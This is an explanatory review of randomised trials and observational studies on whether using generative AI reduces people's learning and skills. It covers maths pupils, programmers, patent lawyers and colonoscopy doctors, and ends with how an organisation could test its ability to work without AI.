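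### Trials that found a loss

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, ran a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 high school pupils. The trial involved four 90-minute maths sessions in about fifty classrooms at one school in Turkey, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some pupils practised with a chatbot that worked like ordinary ChatGPT, some with a version that gave hints, and a control group had no AI. Pupils with the ordinary chatbot got 48% higher marks in practice, but then scored 17% below the control group on an exam without it. Pupils with the hint version scored 127% higher than the control group in practice and about the same on the exam, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*.

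The trial was large and took place in real lessons, but it covered one school and a few hours of teaching. It also tested pupils on topics they were still learning, so it doesn't show that AI makes people forget what they already know.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) found a similar loss among adults. They randomly divided 52 programmers into two equal groups and gave them up to 35 minutes for two tasks using Trio, a package of ready-made code that none of them had used before. One group had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. According to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*, that group averaged 50% on a quiz taken afterwards without AI, while the other group averaged 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, probably because the programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them. The AI group didn't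 finish the tasks significantly faster.

The main weakness is the small sample. With 52 participants, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter of the estimate to nearly twice it. Another weakness is that participants took the quiz straight after the tasks. Shen and Tamkin did the research at Anthropic, which sells coding assistants and had little reason to hope for this result.

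*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. One group worked on fractions or reading questions with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone answered three more questions alone.

| Experiment | Correct after using AI | Correct in the control group |
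|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 57% | 74% |
| Fractions, second version | 71% | 77% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the loss. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, and AI made it easy to solve 3. This removed 26% of the control group but only 3% of the AI group, so more of the weakest people stayed in the AI group. In the second experiment, they screened everyone beforehand with a test without AI, and the gap between the groups shrank from 17 percentage points to 6.

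People are unlikely to forget fractions in a quarter of an hour. The control group had just practised on about a dozen problems, while most of the AI group had asked for the answers. People who had used AI also skipped more questions, although in the second experiment that difference could be due to chance. Correct answers earned no extra money, so some people may have lost interest once they no longer had AI to help them. Liu and colleagues didn't test anyone later, so the effect may be very brief.

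### Trials that found no loss or a gain

In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to solve a business problem in writing, and gave a random group of them an AI assistant. Then, without AI, everyone explained the cause of the problem and answered questions about it. People who had used AI did no worse than the control group. Those with less education did slightly better, by 0.17 standard deviations, which would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 57th. Participants could earn money for good answers in both parts, so they had more reason to pay attention than the people in Liu and colleagues' experiments. But the follow-up covered the same problem, so it doesn't show whether they could have solved a new one without AI.

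Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students randomly allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test without it immediately afterwards, and 3.9 points higher a week later. The later gain is less certain, since a difference that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time if AI had no effect. Cheating may explain part of the immediate gain, because more students in the AI group broke the test rules, and leaving out those who admitted it cuts the gain by nearly half. Nobody broke the rules in the session a week later.

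Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 other studies of AI and learning and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations, so the loss in Turkey isn't typical. However, many studies in this field test systems designed for teaching, which probably do less harm than an ordinary chatbot.

The trial most relevant to employers lasted three months. David Autor, who helped estimate the jobs lost to Chinese imports, and his colleagues randomly gave AI to some of 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms. On a final test without AI, those lawyers beat the others by 0.32 standard deviations, according to the newsletter The Signal. Senior lawyers gained 0.45, while juniors produced both more good work and more poor work. The programme included training in how to use AI for drafting, according to the trial's registration, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, so the training may account for some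 of the gain. In another randomised trial, law students who used AI early also did better later without it, according to the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*.

### Hints, explanations and saved time

People learn more when they use AI to understand the work than when they use it to avoid the work. The best evidence comes from trials that randomly assign people to be steered towards one kind of use. Contractor and Reyes found six such trials, which used methods such as withholding answers or requiring notes. Test scores rose in four of them, by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations, and the other two found no clear difference.

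Comparing people by how they chose to use AI is less reliable. In the second fractions experiment, people who mostly asked for answers later got 65% right alone, while those who asked for hints got 76%, about the same as the control group. But people who had AI available and reported never using it got 89%. They had received no more help than the control group, so they were probably already better at fractions or more motivated, even though an easy test beforehand hadn't shown it. The people who asked for hints may also have been different from the start.

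Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings and sorted most of their AI users into six groups. Average quiz scores were 65% or higher in the three groups that asked for explanations or asked about concepts, and below 40% in the three that relied on AI to write or repair their code. The highest average, 86%, came from a group of only two people, who let the AI write the code and then asked questions until they understood it.

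The effect may also depend on what people do with the time AI saves. Contractor and Reyes gave everyone the same amount of time, and students with AI spent less of it writing and more reading. Outside a laboratory, many people use AI to finish sooner. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports that Strömberg and colleagues followed 26,811 Chinese secondary pupils and estimated that using AI raised homework marks but lowered marks in exams taken without it. Contractor and Reyes add that the loss was concentrated among the pupils who finished their homework fastest, while AI users who took as long as other pupils scored just as well. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), which covers millions of interactions on a maths platform, also links ChatGPT to less study time and less learning. Both studies are observational, so they are weaker evidence of causation than the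 trials, but they cover years of ordinary use.

Experience before using AI seems to help, as it did for the senior patent lawyers. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of a competitive programming site. Those whose practice looked more like AI-assisted work improved more slowly, except for users who had made the rosters of elite contests. This study is also observational, and it infers AI use from patterns in practice. General experience may not be enough, since Shen and Tamkin found that programmers at every level of experience scored lower with AI. All of them were new to Trio, so it may be familiarity with the particular task that helps, by letting people judge the AI's answer.

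### Doctors who already had the skill

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it only on some days. Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4% in the 648 colonoscopies they did without AI.

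This is an observational study, and its main weakness is that the mix of patients may have changed. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more people from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. The drop in detection remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but the patients may have differed in other ways. Busier doctors may also have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no data on how long each examination took.

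Even with the AI switched on, the detection rate was 25.3%, lower than before the centres had AI. Randomised trials find that AI raises detection by about 8 percentage points on average, so with the same doctors and patients one would expect roughly 36%. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the trials overstate the benefit because doctors in them had already got worse at working without AI. But the later patients may also have had fewer growths to find.

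The doctors still did almost half of their colonoscopies without AI, so lack of practice is an unlikely cause of the decline. If the decline is real, they had more likely got used to waiting for the AI to point things out. They might recover from that habit faster than from forgetting a skill, but the study didn't test this.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence on how doctors perform without AI after getting used to it. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, takes the opposite view of AI in colonoscopy and calls the results reassuring.

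### When a profession stops training newcomers

A profession can lose skill even if no individual member does. Suppose a country has 1,000 specialists, and each year 30 retire and 30 newcomers qualify. If the number of newcomers halves, 850 specialists will remain after ten years, and all of them might still pass any test of skill. American rare earth expertise declined in a similar way after the plants closed.

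Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) argues that firms are already giving AI the routine work that used to train juniors, and then hiring fewer of them. The experiments can't test that claim, because they measure what individuals can do after an hour or a few months, and researchers can't randomly assign industries to stop hiring for twenty years. At most, they suggest that newcomers who are hired may learn less if they let AI do the work.

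According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the jobs most exposed to AI between November 2022 and June 2026, and grew by about 10% in less exposed jobs. This is consistent with firms training fewer newcomers, but weaker demand in particular industries could produce the same pattern. The figures also don't measure the skills of the people firms did hire.

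### Whether an organisation could go back

The closest thing to a real test is a 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila, described in Scientific American, of accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. The study found that when they lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

An organisation that lost its AI would need enough staff as well as skill. Suppose 60 people at an insurance office each handled 15 claims a day before it had AI, for a total of 900. With AI, 40 people handle 1,000. If the AI disappeared and each person could manage only 12, the office would handle 480, which is 420 fewer than before it had AI. Having 20 fewer people accounts for 300 of those claims, and slower work accounts for the other 120. Even if retraining brought everyone back to their old speed, the office would handle only 600.

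The office could measure its own sensitivity by switching off the AI for one team on randomly chosen days and comparing speed and errors with records from before it had AI. To measure vulnerability, it would have to leave the AI off for several weeks and see how much of the old speed came back. It would also need to enforce the ban, because in Shen and Tamkin's first two pilot studies, about 35% and 25% of the people told to work without AI used it anyway.

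Asking staff how well they would cope without AI is a poor substitute for testing them. Students in Contractor and Reyes's control group thought AI would have raised their scores a week later by 25.5 percentage points, more than six times the actual gain. Usage records don't help much either. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), they cover huge numbers of people but don't show what anyone is learning, while experiments measure learning on a much smaller scale.

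The office should separately test people hired since it adopted AI. Experienced staff may get their old speed back within weeks, but someone who has never handled a claim alone would need an experienced colleague to teach them the job from the beginning.
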